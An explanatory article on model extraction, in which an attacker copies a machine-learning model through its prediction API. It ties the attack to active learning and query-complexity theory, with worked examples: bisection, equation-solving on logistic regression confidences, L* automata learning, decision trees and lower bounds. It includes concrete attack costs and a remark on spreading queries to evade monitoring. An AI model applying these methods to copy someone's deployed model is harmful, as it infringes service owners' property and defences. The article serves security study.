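# How many queries it takes to copy a machine-learning model: model extraction and active learning

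## How is stealing a model like learning one?

In model extraction, an attacker who can only send inputs to a machine-learning model and read its answers trains a copy of it. The original is called the target model and the copy the substitute model. A query is one input sent to the target, together with its answer. Each query costs money, takes time and adds to the risk of being noticed, so attacks are usually judged by how many queries they need. Learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data a learner needs, has counted such queries since the 1980s, for reasons unrelated to theft.

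The typical setting is a paid prediction service. A company uploads a set of past cases, say loan applicants with a record of who repaid. The service trains a model on them and makes it available through a web interface. A customer can then send in the description of a new applicant and get a prediction back, without seeing the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) or the data it was trained on. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, examined five such services. Four of them returned each prediction with a high-precision confidence value, the probability that the model assigns to its answer. Some accepted inputs with fields left blank. Two of the five, Google and BigML, let the owner of a model charge other people for using it. Google set a minimum of 50 cents per 1,000 queries, and 1,000 queries on BigML cost between 10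 cents and 5 dollars.

People copy such models for several reasons. A customer may want to stop paying per query. An attacker may hope to learn something about the training data from the copy. A spammer who has a copy of the spam filter can test messages against it in private.

### Labels, errors and ways of asking

In learning theory, an unknown function f\* gives every input a label, either a category such as "repays" or "defaults" or, in some problems, a number. The learner sees some inputs with their labels and has to produce a function that labels inputs as f\* does. It searches a hypothesis class, a set of functions fixed in advance, such as all decision trees of a certain size. The version space is the set of hypotheses that agree with every label seen so far, and learning means shrinking it. The problem is realizable if some hypothesis in the class matches f\* exactly, and agnostic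 if there may be no such hypothesis.

The usual measure of error supposes that inputs come from some probability distribution D, and takes the chance that a hypothesis h gets an input from D wrong:

Err(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f\*(x)], with x drawn from D.

For a substitute model, the complement of this error is agreement, the share of test inputs on which the substitute and the target give the same label. Agreement differs from accuracy because a substitute that corrected the target's mistakes would be more accurate but agree with the target less.

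A learner that works from random examples can't guarantee a low error every time, because the examples may turn out to be useless. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning requires only that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, the hypothesis must get at most one input in a thousand wrong in at least 95% of runs, and its error can be any size in the rest. The learner doesn't know D, and the guarantee must hold for every possible D.

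In passive learning the labelled examples arrive at random, while in active learning the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, illustrates the difference with 400 points scattered in two overlapping clouds. A classifier trained on 30 random labels got 70% of the remaining points right. One that used its 30 labels on the points closest to its current boundary got 90%. Settles presents this as a toy example, but it shows why active learning might need fewer labels, because the learner could already have guessed most random labels.

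An active learner can get its inputs in different ways. In query synthesis, it constructs them itself and may request the label of any input, including ones that would never occur in practice. Theorists call such a request a membership query, and the setting learning from membership queries. In pool-based selection, the learner picks from a fixed collection of unlabelled inputs, typically by ranking them all and taking the most useful. In the stream setting, inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner immediately decides whether to request a label for each. Query complexity is the number of queries needed to reach error ε with probability 1 − δ. It is called label complexity when inputs come from a distribution and only label requests are counted.

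An attacker who has a large collection of photographs can use pool-based selection against an image classifier, choosing which photographs to send as queries. Without any data, an attacker can still query a model with a made-up row of numbers.

### The extraction experiment

In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2019), Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues treat this second attacker, who starts with no data, as the general case. They argue that query synthesis is therefore the right kind of active learning to compare with model extraction. They set up the comparison as an experiment with fixed rules.

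A hypothesis class F and an error measure Err are public. A server holds one function f\* from F. The attacker gets a description of F and a budget of q queries; for each input x that it sends, it receives f\*(x). At the end it hands over a hypothesis f̂, and it succeeds if Err(f̂) ≤ ε. An attacker implements an ε-extraction attack of complexity q and confidence γ if

Pr[Err(f̂) ≤ ε] ≥ γ for every f\* in F.

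The probability is only over the attacker's random choices. The guarantee must hold for every f\*, so a budget that is enough for most targets in the class but fails on a few doesn't qualify. This makes q a worst-case figure, and an attack on one particular model may need fewer queries. The experiment must also leave the definition of Err open, because an attacker who knows no distribution D can't measure error against one. For functions of n yes-or-no inputs, Err might be the share of all 2ⁿ possible inputs on which the copy is wrong. For a model that consists of a list of coefficients, it might be the distance between the true list and the copied one.

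The paper's Observation 1 links extraction to learning. If F has a query-synthesis learner with query complexity q(ε, δ), then there is an ε-extraction attack against F with the same query complexity and confidence 1 − δ.

In the proof, the attacker runs the learner. Whenever the learner requests a label for an input, the attacker sends that input to the server and returns the server's answer. When the learner stops, the attacker outputs its hypothesis. The learner runs just as it would with its usual source of labels, because a query-synthesis learner constructs its own inputs and the attacker doesn't have to imitate an input distribution. So the attack succeeds exactly when the learner does, which by assumption happens with probability at least 1 − δ.

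The proof consists of noticing that the two definitions have the same form, but the result is of practical use because it makes every published query-synthesis algorithm an attack that somebody has already analysed. For example, Chandrasekaran and colleagues point to a learning algorithm for Boolean decision trees that Kushilevitz and Mansour published in 1993. Used as an attack, it copies a tree with m nodes and n yes-or-no inputs from labels alone, in a number of queries polynomial in n, m and 1/ε.

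The converse also follows directly from the definitions, although Observation 1 doesn't include it. An attacker who meets the standard for every f\* in F is a query-synthesis learner for F. If theorists prove a lower bound on the number of queries such a learner needs, the same bound applies to any attacker in this experiment, which would make the theory useful to a defender.

### A threshold on a line

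In the standard small example, the target takes a single number as input and outputs 0 if the number is below some cut-off w and 1 otherwise. A lender's model that uses only income could have this form. The attacker knows the form and wants to find w. Dasgupta uses this example in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* to show how large the gap between passive and active learning can be.

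Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the copy may be wrong on at most one input in a thousand (ε = 0.001).

A passive learner collects random labelled inputs and can place its cut-off at the smallest input labelled 1. The copy is then wrong only between the true cut-off w and that point. Its error exceeds ε only if none of the m random inputs fell within ε above w, which happens with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. For ε = 0.001, reducing this probability to 5% takes about 3,000 labels. In general, the number of labels needed is of order 1/ε.

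An active learner finds the cut-off by bisection, starting with a query at 0.5. If the answer is 1, the cut-off is at or below 0.5, and if the answer is 0, it is above. Either answer halves the version space, which began as the whole interval from 0 to 1. Each later query goes to the middle of what is left. After k queries the remaining interval has length 2⁻ᵏ, and any cut-off inside it is wrong on at most that share of inputs. Ten queries reduce this bound to 1/1,024, just under 0.001. Guaranteeing an error of at most ε takes log₂(1/ε) queries, rounded up.

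Bisection therefore takes ten queries where random labelling takes about 3,000, and the gap widens as the attacker aims for a lower error. For an error of one in a million, random labelling takes about 3 million queries and bisection takes 20. Chandrasekaran and colleagues list Amazon's price for single predictions as $0.0001 per query, at which random labelling would cost $300 and bisection a fifth of a cent.

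Bisection can also search a pool of sampled inputs instead of invented ones. Dasgupta's own version draws about 3,000 unlabelled inputs, sorts them, and searches for the point where the hidden labels switch from 0 to 1. It needs as many inputs as before but only 12 labels, and it works even when the inputs are not evenly spread.

The logarithm does not always carry over to other models. Dasgupta uses the threshold mainly as a contrast, then shows that for some targets with straight-line boundaries in two dimensions, any active learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels, which is no better than random sampling.

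### Linear regression in d + 1 answers

The threshold target gives away one bit per query. A target that answers with a real number gives away far more. Linear regression with d inputs computes

f(x) = a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d,

and an attacker who knows this form has d + 1 unknown numbers to find. Each query yields one linear equation in those unknowns. If the d + 1 queried inputs are chosen so that no equation follows from the others, the system has exactly one solution, and it is the target.

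The easiest queries to choose are the all-zero input and, for each feature, the input with a 1 in that place and zeros elsewhere. Suppose d = 2 and the target is 3 + 2x₁ − x₂. The input (0, 0) returns 3, which is a₀. The input (1, 0) returns 5, so a₁ = 2, and the input (0, 1) returns 2, so a₂ = −1. These three queries recover the model completely. Two would not be enough, since two equations in three unknowns leave infinitely many candidates. In the terms of the extraction experiment, this is a 0-extraction attack of complexity d + 1 and confidence 1, meaning that it uses d + 1 queries and always recovers the model exactly.

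Tramèr and colleagues found that the same trick works on logistic regression, one of the most common classifiers, whenever the service returns confidence values. A logistic model computes a linear score like the one above and converts it into a probability p between 0 and 1. The attacker can recover the score by computing log(p / (1 − p)), which turns the problem back into linear regression. On the two-class data sets they tried, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with their targets on every input tested. On Google's service it would have cost less than ten cents. For a given number of features, a model fitted to millions of records takes no more queries to copy than one fitted to a few hundred.

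This attack also differs from bisection in that no query depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can send all the queries in a single batch. It hardly resembles learning, or at least the kind of learning that has to cope with uncertainty. When the service returns only labels, without confidence values, the attacker is back to membership queries, and Tramèr and colleagues then needed up to 100 times as many queries for some types of model.

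### How the two fields met

Security researchers came to membership queries through work on spam. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered a spammer who can send test messages to a filter and see which ones it blocks. They gave algorithms that find a good evasive message against linear filters in a reasonable number of queries. They distinguished this problem from both PAC learning and active learning as usually understood, because the spammer does not need to learn the whole boundary between spam and legitimate mail, there is no distribution over inputs, and success depends on how much value the message loses for the spammer, for example through a weaker sales pitch.

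Eleven years later, Tramèr and colleagues studied the question on commercial services, with copying the model as the goal in itself. They attacked models they had trained in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML. Copying a logistic regression for handwritten digits on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying the largest decision tree they report from BigML took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. They described their work as a practical exploration of learning theory's membership-query setting, and said that algorithms from that theory had seen little use in practice.

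They did not formally define extraction. Chandrasekaran and colleagues did, in their August 2020 USENIX Security Symposium paper, which also contains the extraction experiment. The definition has not settled how hard models are to copy in general. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) still judge existing theory insufficient to quantify the fundamental limits of extraction.

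### Where the likeness fails

In the extraction experiment, the attacker starts with a description of the hypothesis class, but real services do not always provide this much information. When Tramèr and colleagues did their survey, Google did not disclose which training algorithm it used, and Amazon documented only part of the processing that turned a customer's raw input into the model's numerical inputs.

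A wrong guess about the target's hypothesis class can mislead an active learner more than a passive one. In the earlier example of the line between 0 and 1, the target might answer 1 only between 0.3 and 0.6, while the attacker assumes a single cut-off. Using bisection, the attacker queries 0.5 and gets 1, queries 0.25 and gets 0, and closes in on 0.3. The copy then labels everything above 0.3 as 1, which is wrong on 40% of all inputs but matches every answer the attacker received. If the attacker had used 3,000 random queries instead, about 1,200 would have fallen above 0.6. No single cut-off would have fit all the answers, so the attacker would at least have known that the assumption was wrong. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe the general problem that labels chosen to suit one hypothesis class are a biased sample for learning any other. They leave open how well query synthesis works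 when the target comes from a different class than the attacker assumes.

In another respect the attacker is better off than the learner that theorists had in mind. For much of its history active learning assumed a human being who supplies the labels, and people balk at nonsense. Settles recounts an experiment from 1992 in which Baum and Lang let a neural network synthesize images of handwritten characters for people to label. Many of the images were hybrids that showed no recognizable character, and there was nothing sensible to answer. That experience is part of why the field turned to pools and streams of natural inputs. A prediction service has no such trouble. It computes an output for any input in the right format, so query synthesis, an awkward fit for human labellers, suits theft rather well. (It doesn't follow that every query in the theorists' repertoire is on offer. An equivalence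 query, in which the learner proposes a whole hypothesis and hears either "correct" or an input on which it is wrong, is something that Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no service to support.)

An attacker can query any input, but a copy that is right on most possible inputs may still be wrong on the ones customers actually send, if those occupy a small part of the input space. Tramèr and colleagues therefore measured error both on data like the training data and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole space. Chandrasekaran and colleagues concede that the distance between true and copied parameters, which their attacks on linear classifiers minimize, often has no direct correlation with error on real data.

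Label complexity counts only labels, but an attacker may care more about money or about being noticed. A customer who wants to avoid fees gains by copying a model if that costs less than honest use would. For logistic regression with confidence values, this is true for anyone who needs more than d + 1 predictions. Queries are so cheap that copying a target as simple as the threshold costs only thirty cents, even with the wasteful method. Being noticed may worry the attacker more. Zhao and colleagues list query monitoring among the protections open to a service, and an efficient attack can look strange. In the bisection above, the last five of the ten queries all fall within 3% of the input range. An attacker who fears such monitoring might well prefer 3,000 unremarkable queries.

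## How many queries does exact recovery take?

An attacker can copy a linear regression perfectly if the model returns numbers. An attacker who sees only labels can use bisection to get as close to a lender's cut-off as they like, but may never find its exact value. In the late 1980s, the computer scientist Dana Angluin worked out which targets a learner can recover exactly.

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) requires the learner to eventually stop and output a hypothesis that equals the target on every input. In the extraction experiment, this corresponds to an attack with ε = 0 and confidence 1. Besides membership queries, the learner can use equivalence queries, which answer a wrong hypothesis with a counterexample, an input on which it differs from the target. The learner can't choose the counterexample, so its method has to work with any of them. Angluin calls a source that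 answers both kinds of query a minimally adequate teacher.

### Copying a finite automaton

A finite automaton has a finite number of states and reads a string one symbol at a time. Its next state depends only on its current state and the symbol it has just read. It accepts the string if it ends in one of the states designated as accepting. A program that checks whether a postcode is well formed can be a finite automaton. The attacker knows the alphabet but not the states, and learns from each query only whether the target accepts a string.

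Angluin (1987), in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, showed that this is enough for an exact copy if the attacker also has equivalence queries. Her algorithm, L\*, relies on the fact that an attacker can tell states apart without seeing them. If the attacker adds the same ending to two strings and the target accepts one result but rejects the other, the original strings must lead to different states. If no ending separates them, a single state can represent both.

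The attacker records the answers in an observation table. Its rows are a set S of strings, each meant to reach some state, plus every string in S extended by one symbol. Its columns are a set E of endings. The entry for a row and a column is 1 if the target accepts the row's string followed by the column's ending, and 0 if it rejects it. Both sets start with only the empty string, and the attacker then repeats four steps:

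1. Fill in the missing entries with membership queries.
2. Check that the table is closed, meaning that the row of every extended string matches the row of some string in S. If one does not, it belongs to a state not yet in S, so move that string into S and go back to step 1.
3. Check that the table is consistent, meaning that if two strings in S have the same row, they still have the same row after the same symbol is added to both. If they don't, the symbol and the ending that exposed the difference together make a new column. Add it and go back to step 1.
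4. Conjecture an automaton with one state for each different row in S, and submit it as an equivalence query. If a counterexample comes back, add it and all its beginnings to S and go back to step 1.

Suppose the alphabet is a and b, and the target accepts a string if its number of b's is divisible by three, zero included. The target needs three states, one for each remainder.

The attacker first queries the empty string, a and b. The target accepts the first two and rejects b. No string in S has a rejecting row yet, so the table isn't closed. The attacker moves b into S and queries its extensions ba and bb, which the target also rejects. The table is now closed and consistent. The conjecture has two states and accepts exactly the strings that contain no b.

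The first equivalence query returns a counterexample, say bbb, which the target accepts and the conjecture rejects. The attacker adds bb and bbb to S and queries the new extensions bba, bbba and bbbb. The rows for b and bb are now the same, because the target rejects both strings. But appending b to them gives bb, which the target rejects, and bbb, which it accepts, so the table is inconsistent. The attacker therefore adds the ending b as a second column. Filling it takes five new queries (ab, bab, bbab, bbbab and bbbbb), since the attacker already knows the other labels.

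| String | Alone | Followed by b |
|---|---|---|
| (empty), in S | 1 | 0 |
| b, in S | 0 | 0 |
| bb, in S | 0 | 1 |
| bbb, in S | 1 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 |
| ba | 0 | 0 |
| bba | 0 | 1 |
| bbba | 1 | 0 |
| bbbb | 0 | 0 |

The table has three different rows, so the new conjecture has three states, and the second equivalence query returns "yes". The attacker has used 13 membership queries and 2 equivalence queries. (The label of bbb came free with the counterexample.)

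### The bounds, and a shorter way with counterexamples

Let n be the number of states in the smallest automaton that matches the target, k the number of symbols in the alphabet, and ℓ the length of the longest counterexample. Each wrong conjecture leads to a new one with at least one more state, and no conjecture can have more than n states. *Learning to Prove Safety over Parameterised Concurrent Systems* (2017) derives from this a limit of n equivalence queries. *Learning Automata with Name Allocation* (2025) gives the same limit for L\* and puts the number of membership queries at order kn²ℓ. The factor ℓ appears because the attacker adds every prefix of every counterexample to S, and most of these prefixes are no use.

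Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire showed in 1993 that one well-chosen ending from the counterexample is enough. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* explain how to find it. The attacker runs the conjecture on the first i symbols of the counterexample and notes the state it reaches. It then replaces those symbols with the string in S that stands for this state, keeps the rest, and queries the result. When i = 0, the query is the counterexample itself, which the target and conjecture label differently. When i covers the whole counterexample, the query is just a string from S, and its label is the one the conjecture wrongly gave the counterexample. The target's answer must therefore switch at some point between these two extremes. The attacker finds a switch by bisection in about log₂ ℓ queries, just as it would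 find a lender's cut-off.

For the counterexample bbb, the four strings are bbb, bbb, bb and b. The target accepts the first two and rejects the last two. The switch comes at the second b, which is followed by the single letter b, the same ending that L\* found through the inconsistency. But the attacker now adds only bb to S, and the whole run takes 10 membership queries instead of 13.

The saving is much larger for big automata. The Oxford notes bound the number of membership queries by n²(1 + k) + n log₂ ℓ. With 100 states, 10 symbols and counterexamples of 1,000 symbols, that is about 111,000, compared with 100 million for kn²ℓ. In *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning*, Isberner and Steffen (2014) warn that the search is tricky to program correctly, and offer variants that have the same worst case but do better in practice. *A New Approach for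 Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (2021) introduces a different algorithm that needs the same order of queries as Rivest and Schapire's, which is still the best known bound. It also counts the symbols sent, because longer queries take longer to answer. That total is of order kℓn² + nℓ log ℓ, so long counterexamples remain expensive for an attacker who pays by the length of the input.

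### One secret string

L\* depends on its equivalence queries. A lecture at the University of Warsaw explains that infinitely many automata fit any finite set of membership answers, so an attacker with only membership queries can never be sure of having found the right one. Knowing the number of states in advance would remove that uncertainty, but the attack could still take too many queries to be practical.

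Angluin's example is an automaton that, like a password check, accepts one secret string of n bits and rejects everything else (n now counts bits, not states). It has only n + 2 states: one for each number of correct bits read so far, from 0 to n, and one for strings that can no longer match.

In the worst case, the attacker needs 2ⁿ − 1 membership queries to find a secret of n bits. To see why, imagine an opponent who has not yet settled on a secret and rejects every string the attacker tries. Each answer eliminates at most one candidate. While two or more remain, the opponent could still pick any of them without contradicting an earlier answer, so the attacker can't safely stop. For a secret of 40 bits, the automaton has 42 states, and copying it takes up to 1.1 trillion queries, which would cost about $110 million at Amazon's old price of $0.0001 each. Arguments with such an opponent also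 give lower bounds for many other hypothesis classes.

An attacker that can make equivalence queries needs only one. It submits the automaton that rejects every string, and the only possible counterexample is the secret string. This advantage comes from the counterexample, since Angluin proves that the bound of 2ⁿ − 1 still holds if equivalence queries return only "yes" or "no".

### Random tests in place of equivalence queries

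No prediction service answers equivalence queries, but Angluin describes a substitute. The attacker draws inputs at random from a distribution D, queries the target on each, and compares the target's labels with its conjecture's. The first disagreement serves as the counterexample. If all the labels agree, the attacker accepts the conjecture.

The test can go wrong only if the attacker accepts a conjecture whose error is above ε. Such a conjecture survives one random sample with probability at most 1 − ε, and q samples with probability at most (1 − ε)^q, which is no more than e^(−εq). The attacker may have to run many tests, and each is a new opportunity for this mistake. It therefore allows a probability of δ/2 for the first test, δ/4 for the second, and δ/2ⁱ for the i-th, which add up to at most δ however many tests there are. Setting e^(−εq) equal to δ/2ⁱ and solving for q gives the number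 of samples for the i-th test:

qᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first test needs 369 samples and the second 439.

In the three-state example, the first test would probably end early, because the first conjecture is wrong on a third of all ten-letter strings and a few random strings of that length should expose the error. The second conjecture is correct, so the attacker has to test all 439 samples before accepting it. Checking the copy therefore takes over 30 times as many queries as building it, which took 13.

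With this substitution, the attacker gets only a PAC guarantee for inputs from D, not exact recovery. The attacker must also be able to sample from D. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' attacker starts with no data, so it can do this only if D is something simple, such as the uniform distribution. For the 40-bit secret and uniformly random 40-bit strings, the test would almost certainly accept the copy that rejects everything. That copy is wrong on only about one input in a trillion, which is excellent by the PAC standard, but it is useless to anyone who wants the password. If D were the distribution of strings that customers type in, the secret would appear in the samples almost at once, and the attacker would have little need for L\*.

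Angluin also shows that the reverse exchange is inefficient. If the target accepts exactly one n-bit string and every conjecture must do so too, a learner with only equivalence queries may need 2ⁿ − 1 of them, whereas the number of random samples a PAC learner needs grows only in proportion to n. Much of the extra querying in exact recovery is therefore due to inputs that a sampling attacker would almost never see.

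Engineers who use L\* to analyse hardware and software have the same problem, because their systems also answer only membership queries. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (2020) lists the substitutes for equivalence queries in LearnLib, a library of automata-learning algorithms. They include random strings, all strings up to a certain length, and conformance tests, which are sets of strings built systematically from the conjecture. None of them can find a 40-bit secret with few queries, because they also consist of membership queries.

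*Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* shows that a learner can recover an automaton without equivalence queries if a random walk soon passes through every state. The three-state example qualifies, since a random string of a's and b's takes four letters on average to visit all three states. The result doesn't apply to the secret-string automaton, where a random string of 40 bits reaches the accepting state about once in a trillion attempts.

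### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network also reads a sequence one symbol at a time, and after each symbol it updates a list of numbers called its state vector, so it resembles an automaton with a vast number of states. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used L\* to extract small automata from such networks. They wanted to find out what the networks had learned rather than to steal them.

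For a membership query, they ran the network on the string. For an equivalence query, they built a second, crude automaton by dividing the space of state vectors into regions and treating each region as one state. They then explored this automaton and the L\* conjecture in parallel. When the two disagreed on a string, they ran the network on it to see which was wrong. If the conjecture was wrong, the string became a counterexample. If the crude automaton was wrong, they split one of its regions and restarted the comparison. Every counterexample found this way is genuine, but agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network.

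The method did well on networks that had learned simple languages. Weiss and colleagues tested it on seven standard languages over two symbols, whose automata have at most five states, and recovered each correct automaton in under two seconds. They also trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata of various sizes and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. In 36 cases the extraction finished with exactly the language on which they had trained the network.

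They also compared their equivalence test with random sampling. They trained two networks to recognize balanced parentheses among the 26 letters of the alphabet, and limited each extraction to 400 seconds. With their test, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings and handled parentheses nested eight deep. With random strings, agreement was 87% for one network and 94% for the other, and the automata handled nesting only two and three deep. Random strings rarely contain deeply nested parentheses that balance, which is a milder version of the secret-string problem. Someone copying a model through a prediction service would have to use random strings, because the other test uses the network's state vectors, which such a service doesn't reveal.

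Even the better test failed on some networks. One network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. The method soon found that the network mistakenly accepted "25.net", but it could not extract a representative automaton within 400 seconds. L\* had reached a conjecture with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned. An attacker has to copy the function that the network computes, including its mistakes, and that function can be far more complicated than the one the owner intended.

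*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) makes the difficulty more general: even a network that generalizes well on a language with a finite automaton may itself compute something that no finite automaton matches. There is then no n to put into the bound, and L\* could go on adding states forever. Researchers have since extended the approach to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) works with the transformer's internal representations, much as Weiss and colleagues did with state vectors. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) extracts automata that give an output at every state, and still calls equivalence queries to a neural network generally intractable. (Language models that report probabilities also allow conditional queries,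 about how a chosen opening continues, and these have a theory of their own.)

### Decision trees over bits

Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm exactly copies a decision tree with yes-or-no tests from labels alone. For a tree with m nodes and n inputs, the number of queries it needs is polynomial in m and n. The algorithm treats the tree as a weighted sum of parities instead of looking for its tests directly.

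The target's two labels can be written as +1 and −1. A parity takes a group of inputs and is +1 if an even number of them are "yes" and −1 if an odd number are. Every function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities. There are 2ⁿ weights, one for each possible group, but a small tree can't have many large ones. A leaf reached after t questions adds or subtracts 1/2ᵗ in 2ᵗ of the weights, so it contributes at most 1 to the sum of their absolute values, and all the leaves together contribute at most m. If the attacker ignores every weight smaller than ε/m, the squares of the ignored weights add up to at most (ε/m) × m = ε. The share of inputs for which the remaining parities give the wrong sign is no larger than this sum. At most m²/ε weights remain. For a tree with m = 20 nodes, n = 30 inputs and an error of ε = 1%, that is at most 40,000 out of about a billion.

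To find the large weights, the attacker splits the groups by whether they include the first input bit, then splits each half by the second bit, and so on, dropping any branch whose weights are too small to matter. To measure a branch, it queries pairs of inputs with the same later bits but independently chosen earlier ones. Random examples rarely contain such pairs when many later bits must match, so the attacker has to construct them.

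If no path in the tree has more than d questions, every weight is a multiple of 1/2ᵈ. The attacker can then estimate the weights closely enough to round them to their true values, which recovers the target exactly with probability 1 − δ. The number of queries is polynomial in n, 2ᵈ and log(1/δ), so it is reasonable for shallow trees but can be enormous for deep ones. The secret string example shows that membership queries can't avoid this in general, because a tree can check an n-bit secret with n questions in a row, giving it few nodes but a depth of n.

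In 1993 Nader Bshouty showed that a learner that can also make equivalence queries can copy any such tree exactly, whatever its depth, in a number of queries polynomial in n and m. His algorithm uses the fact that a small tree gives two short descriptions of the same function, one listing the paths that end in "yes" and the other listing the paths that end in "no". Its conjectures are formulas made of ANDs and ORs, so the final copy gives the same answers as the tree but does not reproduce its structure.

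An attacker on a real service would again have to replace the equivalence queries with random tests and give up exactness. Bshouty's algorithm would then still guarantee a low error under any distribution the attacker can sample. Kushilevitz and Mansour's guarantee for a given ε covers only the average error over all 2ⁿ inputs, including inputs no customer would send.

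## What sets the smallest possible number of queries?

Bisection shows that ten queries are enough to copy a threshold to within one part in a thousand, but not that five are too few. Proving that requires a lower bound, which holds for every possible attacker. The simplest lower bounds come from counting arguments.

### Counting the answers

Suppose the hypothesis class contains N hypotheses and every answer is yes or no. An attacker that sends q queries can receive at most 2^q different sequences of answers. If the attacker makes no random choices, each sequence leads to only one copy, so it can produce at most 2^q different copies. If N is larger than 2^q, the attacker makes the same copy for at least two targets, and that copy is wrong for at least one of them. Exact recovery therefore takes at least log₂ N queries.

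Using randomness and accepting some risk of failure saves very few queries. If all N targets are equally likely, an attacker with q answers names the right one with probability at most 2^q/N. To succeed with probability γ, it needs at least log₂(γN) queries. For γ = 3/4, that is less than half a query below log₂ N. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) gives a rounded lower bound of log₂ N − 1 for that case.

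The minimum number of queries depends heavily on what the attacker knows beforehand. If the target could be any function of n yes-or-no inputs, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ hypotheses, and the attacker has to query all 2ⁿ possible inputs.

The smallest possible number of queries also depends on how much information each answer contains. There are infinitely many possible linear regressions with d features, but d + 1 answers are enough to recover the right one, because each answer is a real number. Some services reveal even more by returning a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to an input that would reverse the decision ("the loan would be approved if your income were 2,000 higher"). *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single such answer can reveal a whole linear classifier, however many features it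 has.

This works if the service measures the size of a change by straight-line distance. The line from the query to the nearest point on a flat boundary is then perpendicular to the boundary, so its direction gives the boundary's coefficients. If the query is (0, 0) and the counterfactual is (3, 4), the boundary must be 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 25. If the service instead adds up the absolute changes to each feature, the smallest change usually alters only one feature, and the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of features. That number doubles if the service returns only robust counterfactuals, which stay valid when changed slightly.

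### Approximate copies

With yes-or-no answers and infinitely many hypotheses, log₂ N is infinite and exact recovery may never finish. If the attacker tolerates an error of ε, a packing argument still gives a lower bound on the number of queries. If M hypotheses are pairwise more than 2ε apart, no copy can be within ε of two of them, because those two would then be within 2ε of each other. An attacker who always gets within ε of the target can therefore tell which of the M hypotheses is the target, which takes at least log₂ M queries.

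For the threshold with ε = 0.001, 500 cut-offs fit between 0 and 1 with gaps of slightly more than 0.002. Since log₂ 500 is 8.97, no attacker can guarantee this error with fewer than nine queries. Nine are also enough: after nine bisections the remaining interval has length 1/512, and a cut-off placed in its middle is off by at most 1/1,024. (The earlier count of ten allowed the attacker to place the cut-off anywhere in the interval.)

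A larger example is a halfspace through the origin in d = 64 dimensions, a classifier that outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + … + w₆₄x₆₄ is at least zero. Multiplying w by a positive number changes no labels, so the attacker can assume w has length 1. We measure error as the distance between the true and copied w, and set ε to 0.0001.

The possible values of w form the surface of a sphere, on which there are 63 independent directions to move in. Pick points on this surface one after another, each more than 2ε from all the earlier ones, until no more fit. Every point of the surface is then within 2ε of some picked point. But the patch within 2ε of any one point covers less than (2ε)⁶³ of the surface, so there must be more than (1/2ε)⁶³ = 5,000⁶³ picked points. The floor is

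63 × log₂(5,000) ≈ 63 × 12.29 ≈ 774 queries.

The figure of 774 queries is calculated directly from the packing argument and does not come from a published source. At Amazon's old price, that many queries cost about eight cents. The figure depends somewhat on the error measure. If inputs are equally likely to lie in every direction and ε is the share of them that the copy gets wrong, the same calculation gives about 670. Either way, the lower bound rises in proportion to the number of features but only slowly with precision, and a copy ten times as precise needs about 209 more queries.

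### When counting falls short

The counting floor can be far below the number of queries needed. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) gives the example of n inputs of which exactly one has the label 1. Counting gives a floor of log₂ n, but, as with the secret string, each miss rules out only one candidate, so the attacker may need n − 1 queries. Reaching log₂ N requires queries that split the remaining hypotheses about evenly, and a class may not have such queries.

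A better bound has to account for which splits are possible. One attempt uses the fact that an attacker can be sure of the target only when its labelled queries rule out every other hypothesis in the class. Each target has a smallest set of labelled inputs that does this, and the teaching dimension is the size of that set for the target that needs the most inputs. No attacker can guarantee exact recovery with fewer queries than the teaching dimension. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) traces the name to work by Goldman and Kearns on teachers who choose examples for a learner.

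For thresholds on a line of separate inputs, two labels from a teacher are always enough, those of the last input labelled 0 and the first labelled 1. For the class with one positive input, one label is enough. This doesn't give a useful lower bound on queries, because the hard part is finding the positive input, which the teacher already knows.

The extended teaching dimension (XTD) repairs this by covering every concept and not just members of the class, as *Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models* (2016) puts it. A specifying set for any function h is a set of inputs on which at most one hypothesis in the class agrees with h throughout. The XTD is the size of the smallest specifying set for the worst h. In the class whose hypotheses each have one positive input, the worst h labels everything 0. After k labels of 0, n − k hypotheses remain, so a specifying set needs n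 − 1 inputs.

Three classes with 1,024 hypotheses each show how far the measures can differ:

| Hypothesis class | log₂ N | Teaching dimension | XTD | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on 1,023 ordered inputs | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| All functions of 10 separate inputs | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
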